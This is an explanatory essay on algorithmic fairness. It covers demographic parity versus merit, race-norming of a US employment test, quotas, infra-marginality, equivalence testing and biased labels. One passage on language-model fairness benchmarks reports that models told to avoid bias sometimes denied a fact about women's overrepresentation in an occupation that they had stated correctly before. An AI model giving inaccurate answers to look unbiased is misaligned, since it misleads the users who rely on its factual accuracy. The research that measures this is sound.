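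Hedden's argument leaves room for parity. It concerns whether predictions are unfair to individuals because of their group membership. Hedden allows that unfairness may lie elsewhere, for instance in the background conditions of society or in how people use the predictions. One remedy Hedden mentions is to set different risk thresholds for different groups. The firm could therefore accept the whole argument, keep its perfect predictor and still hire 500 people from each group. The argument shows that unequal selection rates don't prove a predictor unfair, but it leaves open whether the firm would wrong the 100 candidates by turning them away.

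In a further example, Hedden assigns people to two rooms at random. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* that some critics also doubt whether we can learn from such artificial groups what fairness requires for real ones. Hellman cites the philosopher Grant, who points out that poor people who would repay a loan often have trouble proving it, because they share many features with people who would not. This is a serious problem for real lenders, but it does not affect the argument about a perfect predictor, which would recognise every reliable borrower.

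### Should scores reflect group differences?

The philosopher Benjamin Eva thinks that fairness can require scores to differ between groups. Eva's criterion, base rate tracking, requires the gap between the groups' average scores to match the gap between their base rates:

average score in group 0 − average score in group 1 = p₀ − p₁.

With scores from 0 to 100, the averages in the hiring example would have to be 20 points apart. Parity for scores requires equal averages, so the two criteria conflict whenever base rates differ. Eva relies on the intuition that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier.

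Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than the form of calibration that requires a score to equal the success rate. Calibration would fix the average scores at 60 and 40, whereas base rate tracking would also accept 70 and 50. They also proved that base rate tracking conflicts with equalized odds in all but trivial cases. For yes-or-no decisions, the conflict follows from the identity used earlier, since under equalized odds the gap in selection rates matches the gap in base rates only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

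In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva links the criterion to Dwork and colleagues' principle that similar individuals should be treated similarly. That would make the criterion attractive to people who think of merit in terms of individuals.

Hellman doubts that everyone shares Eva's intuition. Airports scan every passenger's bags, even though some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden. Many people think this is fair precisely because it ignores differences in risk, and that extra screening of high-risk passengers could be unfair. The example is a good objection to the claim that fairness always requires treatment to track group differences, but it doesn't transfer easily to hiring. An airport can scan every bag, whereas a firm with 1,000 jobs and 2,000 applicants has to reject half the applicants and needs some basis for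 choosing.

A firm need not select on present ability alone. *Relative notions of fairness* points out that an employer might aim to hire people who will accept low pay, and could then treat similar applicants alike without rewarding merit. Applicants might think that need matters, or how much each person would benefit from the job. If the firm accepts aims like these, the 100 candidates can no longer argue from ability alone. But need and benefit support equal selection rates only if they are spread equally across the groups. If group 1 were much needier, need would support hiring more than 500 people from it.

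### A quota that raised competence

The hiring example assumes that the firm would choose the best people if parity did not stop it. In practice, the people who choose may have reasons to avoid the best candidates. Besley, Folke and colleagues (2017), in *Gender Quotas and the Crisis of the Mediocre Man*, studied Swedish local politics, where a quota seems to have weakened such reasons.

In 1993, Sweden's Social Democratic party required its local branches to alternate men and women on their lists of candidates. Local leaders strongly influenced these lists. A leader who recruited talented colleagues improved the party's chances at the election but also made himself easier to replace. Besley and colleagues expected mediocre leaders to protect themselves by choosing mediocre candidates, and found that less competent leaders did tend to have less competent colleagues.

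They measured competence by comparing each politician's income with that of people of the same sex and of similar age, education, industry and municipality. A politician counted as competent if the difference was above the median for elected politicians in the same party. This is an odd measure of political skill, but Besley and colleagues checked it against other evidence. Politicians who counted as competent won more personal votes and were more likely to be re-elected, and the men among them had scored higher on military tests of intelligence and leadership.

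The quota changed some branches much more than others, since some already had nearly as many women as men. Besley and colleagues measured this change as the increase in women's share of the party's elected politicians in each municipality between 1991 and 1994, which averaged about 10 percentage points. They then compared changes in competence between municipalities where women's share rose more and those where it rose less. The main comparison covered branches that had complied with the quota and had a man at the top of the list in 1991.

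Where the bite was 10 points larger, the share of competent men rose 4.4 points more, from an average of about 50%. The share of competent women did not change significantly. Much of the improvement seems to have come from mediocre male leaders resigning and more competent successors choosing better candidates.

The design supports a causal reading. Before 1994, competence had not followed a different trend in the municipalities where the Social Democrats' quota would force the most change, and the quota had no effect on the competence of Conservative or Centre Party politicians in the same places. But the effect lasted only about three elections, and by 2014 competence had returned to its initial level.

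The Swedish quota equalised the numbers of men and women on a list, which is the same as parity only if equal numbers of each want a place. The study also gives no reason to expect a gain in a firm that already hires the best people. It is good evidence that quotas need not lower competence, and it suggests looking at how selectors behaved before the quota.

### The General Aptitude Test Battery

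Selectors sometimes want the most able people but have only a weak test of ability. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service used the General Aptitude Test Battery to decide which job seekers to refer to employers. In 1981, according to the National Association of Scholars' *The Score*, it began scoring black and Hispanic applicants within their own groups, a practice critics called race-norming.

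The service turned each applicant's raw score into a percentile among workers in the applicant's own group (black, Hispanic or other), then referred people in order of percentile. For one family of jobs, a black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both received a 70. Employers saw the 70, but not the applicant's group or the size of the adjustment. If applicants resembled the workers they were compared with, the service would refer the same share of each group, which is parity in referrals.

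William Bradford Reynolds, a former head of civil rights at the Justice Department, considered the practice to be intentional racial discrimination. A committee of scientists examined it in the National Research Council's *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989).

The committee estimated the test's validity, meaning the correlation between scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance, at about 0.3. It was between 0.2 and 0.4 for roughly 90% of the jobs studied. At 0.3, many low scorers would be good at the job. For example, a person who scores at the 16th percentile still has a 38% chance of being an above-average worker, according to the National Academies chapter *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*.

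The chapter illustrates the consequences with 136 carpenters who were already employed. The committee divided them by whether their supervisors rated them good or poor workers, and by whether they would pass the test at an arbitrary cut-off.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who passed | 60 | 8 |
| Good workers who failed | 11 | 8 |
| Poor workers who passed | 9 | 5 |
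| Poor workers who failed | 11 | 24 |
| Total | 91 | 45 |

The test would have rejected half of the good black carpenters (8 of 16) but only 15% of the good white ones (11 of 71). Yet among those who passed, 38% of black carpenters were poor workers, compared with 13% of white carpenters. So the test disadvantaged able black workers even though it overestimated the performance of black carpenters as a group. The numbers are small and the ratings may have been biased, but in general, when a test is imperfect and one group has a lower average score, a larger share of that group's good workers fall below the cut-off.

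The size of the problem depends on the validity, r. Suppose that the groups' average test scores differ by m standard deviations and that a given score predicts the same performance in both groups. Average performance then differs by r × m. That difference in performance accounts for only r × r × m of the gap in test scores. The rest,

(1 − r²) × m,

separates people who would do the job equally well. With r = 0.3, this is 91% of the gap. Within-group percentiles remove the whole gap, so they come very close to giving equally good workers the same chance of referral.

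Within-group percentiles also reduce accuracy only slightly. In one of the committee's calculations, the Employment Service refers the top 20% of majority applicants. It would refer about 4% of minority applicants if it ranked everyone by raw score, and 20% if it used within-group percentiles. Using percentiles would lower the correlation between the ranking scores and job performance from 0.22 to 0.20, or from 0.23 to 0.18 under less favourable assumptions. The committee considered the smaller drop trivial for an employer who hires one candidate in three, but warned that it matters much more when there are 10 or 20 good candidates for each job.

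The National Academies committee recommended that the service keep adjusting the scores of black and Hispanic applicants, but objected to the secrecy. It wanted employers and applicants to see each applicant's percentile within a named group, along with the applicant's estimated chance of being an above-average worker. It also asked the service to study a compromise in which it would refer everyone who qualified on either the raw or the adjusted ranking. In an example with two jobs and four planned referrals, the employer would see six people. No white applicant would lose a referral, but each would face more competition.

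The committee argued mainly from present ability. It wanted good workers to have about the same chance of referral whatever their race, which is what Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity. Adjusting the scores achieved both this and near-parity only because the test was so weak. At a validity of 0.9, the formula would justify removing just 19% of the gap, and with a perfect test it would justify no adjustment. So the argument does not support the firm that knows exactly who is good and still turns away 100 good candidates.

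Labor Secretary Elizabeth Dole later suspended the test altogether. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991) criticised her for abandoning a valid test when the problem was the scoring. It also objected that race-norming attributed score differences to race alone, when poor education and limited opportunities could be the cause. That objection is fair if the aim is to reward potential, because the service gave black applicants from excellent and bad schools the same adjustment. It is weaker against the committee's argument, which depends on the test's errors, not on why the averages differ.

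Congress banned such adjustments in section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which makes it unlawful to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, 2011). The Wisconsin Attorney General (1992) concluded from the legislative history that race-norming was the practice Congress meant to stop. But the wording is broad enough to cover the (1 − r²) adjustment too, even though that adjustment is meant to treat equally able workers alike.

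### What the public thinks

People still disagree about whether favouring a disadvantaged group is fair. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 participants in total. Participants read about an algorithm that recommended applicants for interviews or defendants for release on bail. The algorithm favoured historically marginalised groups, favoured historically privileged groups or treated everyone equally, depending on the version. A control version did not mention groups.

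Participants of all political leanings and backgrounds approved of equal treatment and disliked the algorithm that favoured privileged groups. They disagreed about the "affirmative" algorithm, which favoured marginalised groups. In the hiring experiment, liberals rated it as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives considered it as unfair as favouring the privileged. In the bail experiment, opinions divided by race, with members of racial minorities more favourable.

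These results do not measure support for parity. The affirmative algorithm favoured marginalised people over others with similar qualifications or criminal records, so someone could approve of it and still object to hiring 100 people who would do the job badly. The split seems to depend partly on whom people regard as marginalised, if anyone. Lima and colleagues told some participants that hiring or bail decisions had been systematically unjust, and this had no effect on their opinion of the affirmative algorithm.

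## What does it mean for a protected attribute to be irrelevant to the target?

The firm's conflict between parity and merit arose because 60% of group 0 would do the job well, compared with 40% of group 1. The irrelevance condition would avoid this conflict by reserving parity for cases with strong evidence that the protected attribute is irrelevant to the target. But "irrelevant" has at least four meanings. The groups may have equal base rates. Group membership may add no information to what the firm already knows about each applicant. It may have no causal effect on job performance. Or it may be something that ought not to count, whatever it predicts. An attribute can be irrelevant in one sense and relevant in another, and parity makes some loss of accuracy unavoidable unless the base rates are equal.

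### Equal base rates

On the plainest reading, the attribute is irrelevant if

P(Y=1 | A=0) = P(Y=1 | A=1).

A protected attribute is irrelevant to the target when the two are statistically independent, meaning that the target is distributed the same way in every group. This is true if 500 of the 1,000 applicants in each group would do the job well, but not if 600 would in one group and 400 in the other.

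When the equation holds, the lower bound on error under parity is zero.

The equation compares whole groups, and it can hold for one target or pool of people but fail for another. Two groups might be equally good at driving a van but not at lifting heavy loads. They might also be equally able in the general population but not among applicants, if the firm's reputation puts off the best people in one group.

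### No added information

Let X stand for everything else the firm knows about an applicant. The attribute adds no information if

P(Y=1 | X=x, A=0) = P(Y=1 | X=x, A=1), for every value x.

Suppose 800 applicants in group 0 and 400 in group 1 have completed an apprenticeship. In both groups, 70% of those who completed one would do the job well, compared with 20% of those who did not. The base rates are still 60% and 40%, but once the firm knows whether an applicant completed an apprenticeship, knowing their group does not help it predict whether they would do the job well.

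When a protected attribute adds no predictive power, there is good reason to leave it out, and Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) conclude in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a designer can do so safely. They point out that a program could then learn from the records of white men alone and, given enough of them, predict just as well for everyone else. Representative data are often most important when the attribute does add information, so people who want both representative data and the removal of protected attributes are asking for two things that matter in different circumstances.

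Leaving the attribute out does not produce parity, however. If the firm can hire as many people as it likes and wants everyone who is more likely than not to succeed, it will hire all the former apprentices, who make up 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. The gap in selection rates is then 40 percentage points, twice the gap in base rates.

When the attribute adds information about the target, leaving it out can hold the groups to different standards. COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, does not take sex into account. In Broward County, Florida, about 55% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65% of men with the same score, according to Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023). Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A judge who detains everyone with a seven therefore detains women at a lower level of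 risk than men.

Whether an attribute adds information depends on what else the firm knows. If the firm knows nothing else, the attribute is irrelevant exactly when the groups have equal base rates. If the firm already knows exactly who will do well, no attribute can add information, even when 60% of one group and 40% of the other will do well.

The attribute can also improve predictions when base rates are equal. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants in each group are good, and the firm sets a written test that no poor applicant passes. All 500 good applicants in group 0 pass, but only 300 in group 1 do, because the test is in their second language. Someone from group 0 who failed has no chance of doing the job well, while someone from group 1 who failed has a 29% chance (200 of 700). Using the attribute would help the firm judge applicants more accurately and make up for a fault in the test.

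### No causal effect

A third test imagines changing the attribute. Write Y(0) for how a person would turn out as a member of group 0, and Y(1) for how the same person would turn out as a member of group 1. The attribute has no average causal effect on the target if

P(Y(0)=1) = P(Y(1)=1).

The equation compares the same people in two imagined situations, whereas equal base rates concern two sets of different people.

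Base rates can differ between groups even when the attribute has no effect on the target, if something else influences both the attribute and the target. Suppose the two groups are religions, and one region of the country has much better technical schools. In group 0, 800 applicants grew up in that region, and in group 1, 400 did. As in the apprenticeship example, 70% of applicants from the region would do the job well, compared with 20% of those from elsewhere. Converting to the other religion would not make anyone better or worse at the job, but the base rates are still 60% and 40%, so parity would harm the firm as much as it did before.

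A protected attribute can also be relevant to the target even when base rates are equal. If teachers neglect pupils from group 1, membership of the group lowers their skill. But if more of group 1 also happens to live near the good schools, the two influences could cancel out and leave equal base rates.

It is hard even to say what the test means for race and sex. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite the statistician's slogan "no causation without manipulation", which means that an analyst who wants to measure the effect of race has to specify what changing someone's race would involve. Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by changing only what a decision-maker perceives, such as the name on a job application. This is a good way to test whether race affects the decision, but not whether it affects how well someone does the job.

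In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hellman describes an argument by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann about a program that predicts success in computer programming from whether someone majored in mathematics. Society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it. If being likely to study mathematics is part of what it is to be a man in that society, we cannot imagine changing a person's sex while holding everything else fixed. Weinberger replies that causal analysis still works if it focuses on the signals of sex and race.

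Someone who calls an attribute causally irrelevant also has to say whether they mean it has no direct effect or no effect at all. In one of Corbett-Davies and colleagues' examples, race affects students' educational opportunities, which affect how well prepared they are for college and, in turn, whether they graduate. Race has no direct effect on graduation in this example, but it has an indirect one through schooling.

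Requiring that race have no influence on the *decision*, by any route, would avoid these questions, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that a strict version of this requirement can force a college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications. This happens if a student with any given test score might have had any other score if their race had been different. The resulting lottery satisfies demographic parity, but it makes no use of predictions about applicants.

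### Moral irrelevance

Car insurers may charge men more because men have more accidents. A critic can accept the accident figures and still object that a person's sex should not affect the price. This critic considers sex morally irrelevant. An attribute is irrelevant in this sense if using it would be unacceptable no matter how well it predicted the target.

If d(x, a) is the decision for someone with features x in group a, the simplest way to respect moral irrelevance is to require

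d(x, 0) = d(x, 1), for every value x.

The target does not appear in this equation, so data on accidents cannot confirm or refute the critic's view. The critic's view also does not change the accident rates, so if base rates differ, parity causes the same unavoidable loss of accuracy whether or not the attribute ought to count.

Moral irrelevance also does not imply demographic parity. An insurer that ignores sex and sets prices by driving record will still charge men more on average if men have worse records. To justify parity, the critic has to add that men and women ought to fare equally well overall, which is a much stronger claim than that insurers should ignore sex.

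Philosophers disagree even about the weaker claim. According to Hellman, some think fairness forbids judging people by their membership in certain groups. Others, such as Eidelson, would allow it as long as the decision-maker also considers how a person's own choices distinguish them from the group.

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* includes a case in which these demands conflict. Everyone in room A has a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, and everyone in room B has one that lands heads 30% of the time. The coins have no labels, so a person's room is the only clue. A predictor that ignores the rooms must give everyone the same score, and that score will be wrong for at least one room. Hedden would be inclined to give up the ban on using the room. That seems right for coins, but a person who thinks race morally irrelevant might reasonably prefer less accurate scores to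 ones that use race.

### Why equal base rates do not make parity free

Even when base rates are equal, parity can be costly for a firm that cannot tell exactly who will succeed, as in the earlier example of uninformative application forms. Parity can also lower profits without adding any mistakes.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In group 0, everyone has a 50% chance of success. In group 1, half have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance, so the base rate is 50% in both groups. The firm gains $20,000 from each hire who succeeds and loses $30,000 on each who fails. It breaks even on an applicant with a 60% chance of success, so it hires only applicants with a higher chance. It hires nobody from group 0 and 500 people from group 1, and expects to gain $7.5 million.

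The most profitable way to reach parity is to keep those 500 and add 500 people from group 0, on whom the firm expects to lose $5,000 each. Its gain falls to $5 million. Parity has cost it a third of its profit even though the base rates are equal. (The expected number of mistakes does not change, since hiring and rejecting someone with a 50% chance are equally likely to be wrong. The loss arises because a bad hire costs more than a good one earns.)

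Lowering the bar to 40% would reverse the gap, because the firm would hire all of group 0 and still only half of group 1. The gap is therefore a poor guide to which group the firm favours, since the firm applies the same standard to everyone in both cases. No bar between 10% and 90% selects equal shares of the two groups.

For parity to hold at every bar, the applicants' chances must be spread in the same way in both groups, which is a stronger condition than equal base rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the most beneficial rule violates parity for almost every set of risk distributions (the ways in which chances can be spread within each group). "Almost every" has a technical meaning here, similar to the sense in which a number picked at random between 0 and 1 is almost certain not to be exactly one half. The theorem therefore rules out exact parity in almost every case, but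 it doesn't show that the gap will be large. Two groups with nearly the same spread of chances could have selection rates that differ by a fraction of a percentage point.

The spread of chances also depends partly on how much the firm knows about applicants. If everyone in group 0 has a 50% chance only because their application forms are uninformative, a work trial would reveal that some of them are excellent and others hopeless. As the firm learns more, each applicant's chance moves towards 0% or 100%, and with equal base rates the selection rates move towards equality. The firm might then do better to spend money on work trials than on imposing parity.

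Hedden's main example has the same structure but no uninformative forms. Forty people each receive a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then go to one of two rooms at random. The predictor predicts heads for every coin whose labeled chance is above 50%.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins above 50% | 12 coins at 75% | 10 coins at 60% |
| Coins below 50% | 8 coins at 12.5% | 10 coins at 40% |
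| Expected heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The base rates are equal, but the predictor selects 60% of room A and 50% of room B. It also violates equalized odds, because its true positive rate is 90% in room A (9 of 10) and 60% in room B (6 of 10). Hedden considers it perfectly fair, since it uses only the label and nobody's room influences their coin.

The room is irrelevant in all four senses. The base rates match, the room adds no information about the label, it has no effect on the coin, and nobody thinks it ought to count. Parity still fails, so even the strongest evidence that an attribute is irrelevant could not show that unequal selection rates are a sign of unfairness.

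The example is a less persuasive guide to large groups. With only 20 people in each room, about three-quarters of random assignments would produce a gap at least this big, but with 20,000 in each, the gap would usually be less than one percentage point. Hedden concedes that the rooms are not realistic and that real groups with equal base rates probably have at least similar distributions of risk. A large gap between large groups with equal base rates therefore needs an explanation other than chance, such as a difference in how much the firm knows about them.

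Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. A marginal applicant only just clears the bar. On Corbett-Davies and Goel's view, as Hedden describes it, fairness depends on marginal applicants, so the least promising woman a firm hires should be exactly as promising as the least promising man. Selection rates also depend on everyone far above or below the bar, so they can differ even when the standard is the same. Researchers first encountered the problem when looking for discrimination in human decisions. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) turns the idea into a measure of how far a program's decisions depart from those that a single threshold would give. By this measure, the firm that hires 500 people from each group for the sake of parity becomes less fair.

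### Different causes can produce the same statistics

If irrelevance means equal base rates across groups, an auditor can check it by counting, provided the labels are accurate. Hardt and colleagues showed that statistics from the data may not be enough to tell whether the other kinds of irrelevance hold.

They described two imaginary worlds, which we can illustrate with a lender. They coded the attribute A and the target Y as −1 or 1, with Y = 1 for people who repay. In both worlds, 88% of people with A = 1 repay and 12% of people with A = −1 do.

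In one world, the lender sees each applicant's financial record, which is equal to Y plus random noise. The record is a useful but imperfect sign of whether the person will repay. Since repayment also differs between the groups, the lender predicts better by adding the attribute, and the best score is

R = A + record.

In the other world, the lender sees each applicant's income. Income tends to be higher in one group, but a person's chance of repaying depends on income alone. The best score is simply

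R = income.

Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of income so that it exactly matches that of A + record. In both worlds, the chance that someone with score R will repay is

1 / (1 + e^(−2R)).

A score of 0.5 means a 73% chance. In the world with financial records, a person with A = 1 gets that score with a record of −0.5, whereas a person with A = −1 needs a record of 1.5, which looks like profiling. In the world with incomes, both people have the same income and the lender never considers their group. But an auditor who has only the scores, groups and outcomes will find identical figures in both worlds, so both lenders must get the same result on any test based on those figures, and both fail demographic parity.

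Even with access to the features, an auditor may be unable to tell whether a protected attribute is irrelevant to the target. Hardt and colleagues point out that one could build a dataset in which income equals the protected attribute A plus the financial record. A then adds information about the target if we know only the record, but adds none once we know the income. The data fit two causal stories, and an auditor who doesn't know what the features mean cannot choose between them.

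The two worlds in this artificial example match only because Hardt and colleagues designed them to. The example proves that an auditor cannot always tell from statistics alone whether an attribute is causally irrelevant. Someone who knows how people came to have their incomes, or who can run an experiment, has more evidence.

### The same attribute in different tasks

In medicine, group membership sometimes clearly predicts the target. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used a national survey of about 15,000 American adults to estimate the risk of diabetes from age, race and body mass index (weight relative to height). About 11% of Asian Americans had diabetes, compared with 9% of white Americans. If doctors screened everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, a difference of 12 percentage points in selection rates, although the base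 rates differed by only two points.

Race also adds information beyond the other features. Asian patients have diabetes more often than white patients of the same age and body mass index. A model without race underestimates Asian patients' risk, so a nominal threshold of 1.5% works like a threshold of 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. Screening 75% of each group to reach parity would also set a higher threshold for Asian patients, 2.2% compared with 1% for white patients. In both cases, doctors would miss some Asian patients at relatively high risk and test some white patients who have little to gain.

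But the figures don't show that race causes diabetes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn against that reading and think the difference probably reflects a mix of environmental and genetic factors. They also acknowledge that race-specific tools might encourage false ideas about inherent differences between races. A doctor could agree that race predicts diabetes and still hesitate to use it.

Screening rules that don't use race can show the same pattern. In *Detecting Dysglycemia Using the 2015 United States Preventive Services Task Force Screening*, a study of patients at community health centres, the national criteria identified 54.5% of white patients who developed abnormal blood sugar but only 37.7% of Hispanic patients who did. More of the minority patients had developed it before age 40 and at a normal weight. *Clinical performance and health equity implications* reports that experts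 have since recommended a lower threshold for Asian adults, starting at a body mass index of 23.

Race can be worth using in a medical prediction for some patients and not for others, even within a single task. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* compared models that predict whether bowel cancer will return. At a 5% risk threshold, a model that included race gave a higher net benefit for Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, while the model without race did better for white and Black patients.

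Tests of language models, the programs behind chatbots, show the same thing across a wider range of tasks. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for such models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by never distinguishing between groups. They wrote 16,000 questions in which the right answer treats the groups differently half the time and the same the other half. One question is which headpiece a clothing shop that bans hats might refuse to let a job applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because American law generally requires employers to accommodate religious dress.

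"Difference awareness" is the share of questions a model answers correctly among those that call for treating groups differently. A model could raise this score by always treating groups differently, so a second measure penalises it for doing so when it should not. Two models that scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests rarely exceeded 0.75 on either measure, where guessing would score 0.33. Telling a model to avoid bias usually lowered its difference awareness. After that instruction, some models denied that women were overrepresented in an occupation, though they had correctly said so before.

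Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. They had ten models, including several released in 2026, decide whether group membership mattered in the situation before answering the question. This gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. The procedure resembles the irrelevance condition, which also makes equal treatment depend on a prior judgement about relevance. However, when Zhang and colleagues corrected a model's judgement about relevance, its final decision sometimes failed to improve or got worse.

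Two questions that differ only in occupation ask whether there should be an effort to increase the representation of Black or white Americans in that occupation. For sewing machine operators, the expected answer is that neither group needs one. For college and university teachers, the expected answer is that Black Americans do, because they are severely underrepresented.

That answer depends on a value as well as a fact, since someone could accept the figures on teachers and still oppose the effort. Wang and colleagues separate the two by labelling half of their tests descriptive and half normative, and they expect some users to reject the values in the normative ones. Zhang and colleagues used only the normative tests, so their scores partly measure agreement with the question writers' values.

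## What evidence would show that the attribute is irrelevant?

The simplest claim of irrelevance is that two groups have equal base rates. Suppose a firm hires 100 people from each group at random, and 30 from group 0 and 38 from group 1 do the job well. The usual test finds no significant difference, but this does not show that the base rates are equal, because the results are compatible with anything from a 5-point advantage for group 0 to a 21-point advantage for group 1. With samples this small, the test would miss a real difference between 30% and 40% about two times in three, and with smaller samples it would miss it even more often.

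### Equivalence testing

An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. The firm picks a margin, the largest difference in base rates it is willing to ignore, and assumes that the true difference is at least that large. It declares the base rates equivalent only if the data rule this out in both directions. To check this, it calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and sees whether the whole interval lies inside the margin. This gives the test a 5% significance level, so if the true difference is as large as the margin, the firm will wrongly declare equivalence at most 5% of the time.

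If both base rates are near p = 30% and the margin m is 5 points, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.645)² / m² = 0.42 × 10.8 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,800.

One 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level, and the other from 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of declaring equivalence if the base rates are equal. With 1,800 people per group, the observed difference has to be smaller than about 2.5 points to pass. If the true difference is 2 points, which is well inside the margin, the chance of passing falls to a little over 60%.

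Halving the margin quadruples the sample needed. A margin of 2.5 points requires about 7,300 people per group, and a margin of one point about 45,000. One way to choose the margin is by how much error parity would cause if base rates differed by that amount. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, a 5-point difference in base rates means that the two groups' error rates under parity add up to at least 5%, so a firm that would accept this much error can reasonably use a 5-point margin. For rare outcomes, a ratio works better than a margin in points, because base rates of 1% and 5% would fall within a 5-point margin despite differing fivefold. Drug regulators commonly use a ratio for generic medicines, requiring the confidence interval for absorption relative to the original drug to lie between 80% and 125%. The firm should fix the margin before looking at the data, so that it can't choose one that gives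 the answer it wants.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) used a margin in this way in a study of language models that ranked people for hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the five models showed a demographic difference that remained significant after statistical correction. The study could rule out a penalty as large as the published 0.067 ranking positions, but only for hiring. Its tests for lending and triage could detect only differences of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so finding no difference there was weak evidence that none existed.

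A null result can also come from a bad tool. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that a program for screening résumés may seem unbiased because it is incompetent. For example, a program that scored applicants at random would treat every group alike.

Even convincing evidence that groups have equal averages may not show that the attribute is irrelevant. *Optimal data-driven hiring with equity for underrepresented groups* (2022) tested a hiring policy on data about American law students, in which the predicted outcome had nearly the same average for women and men. Women made up 44% of the students, but without a fairness constraint the policy picked a woman only 40% of the time, because selection depends on the extremes of each group.

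### Labels that record past decisions

A larger sample does not help if the labels are wrong in ways that differ between groups, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Arrest records reflect policing as well as crime, and promotions reflect managers' opinions as well as performance. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, cite evidence that arrest rates for some offences differ greatly between groups that commit them at similar rates. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a program at St George's Hospital Medical School that learned from records of earlier manual screening. Staff had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, which non-native speakers made more often. The program therefore came to associate race, birthplace and address with rejection, and continued to do so after non-native applicants' English improved.

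Makhlouf and colleagues give two more examples. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool for assessing the risk of child abuse relied partly on calls to a hotline, and people reported non-white families much more often than white ones. A program that predicted health spending was biased against African Americans, who had previously spent less on health services.

A past decision can also help cause the outcome. *Testing discrimination in practice*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, points out that higher interest rates make borrowers more likely to default. If banks charge one group higher rates, its members will default more often, and the records will accurately show a difference that the banks helped create.

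The firm can at least calculate how much label bias it would take to explain a difference. If managers rate a share v of a group's good workers as poor, the labels show a rate of

(1 − v) × base rate.

Suppose 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 are labeled as good workers, and the firm suspects that managers underrate only group 1. For the true base rates to be equal, managers would have to be underrating a third of the good workers in group 1. The firm can then check whether managers underrate that many, since the calculation alone doesn't show that they do.

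Bias can also hide a real difference. If the true base rates are 40% and 30%, and managers underrate a quarter of the good workers in the group with the higher rate, the labels will show 30% for both. With enough records, an equivalence test would then support the false conclusion that the true base rates are equal.

### People missing from the data

A firm usually learns how people perform only if it hires them, and a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In the earlier apprenticeship example, 70% of former apprentices in each group would do the job well, but the groups' base rates were 60% and 40%. A firm that hired only former apprentices would see 70% of its recruits from each group succeed. With thousands of employee records, it could pass a strict equivalence test and still wrongly conclude that the two groups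 of applicants had equal base rates.

The firm could avoid the selective labels problem by hiring a random sample of all applicants. *Testing discrimination in practice* notes that such experiments raise ethical concerns and are rare. Selective labels are less of a problem when a program automates a judgement about something already present, such as whether an online comment is harassment, because people can label every case.

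Applicants can also differ from the population. Suppose half of each group could do the job well, but half of the capable people in group 1 don't apply because they expect rejection. The base rate among applicants is then 50% in group 0 and 33% in group 1. A national survey showing equal ability would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that this firm could adopt parity without making its hiring less accurate. The firm's own figures could also go out of date quickly, because adopting parity might persuade the capable people who stayed away to apply.

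### Berkeley's admissions figures

Even when records are complete and accurate, dividing the data differently can reverse a comparison, as the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues found in the Berkeley case described earlier. In 1973, the graduate school admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. The results for the six largest departments follow.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
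|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments, but a much lower one overall. About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. If women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions as men, and each department had kept its admission rate for women, 52% of women would have got in. That estimate depends heavily on the 133 women who applied to departments A and B.

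Berkeley's figures are selection rates, but the same arithmetic applies to base rates. Anyone who claims that sex is irrelevant to job performance therefore has to specify whether they mean among all applicants together or among applicants for each kind of job.

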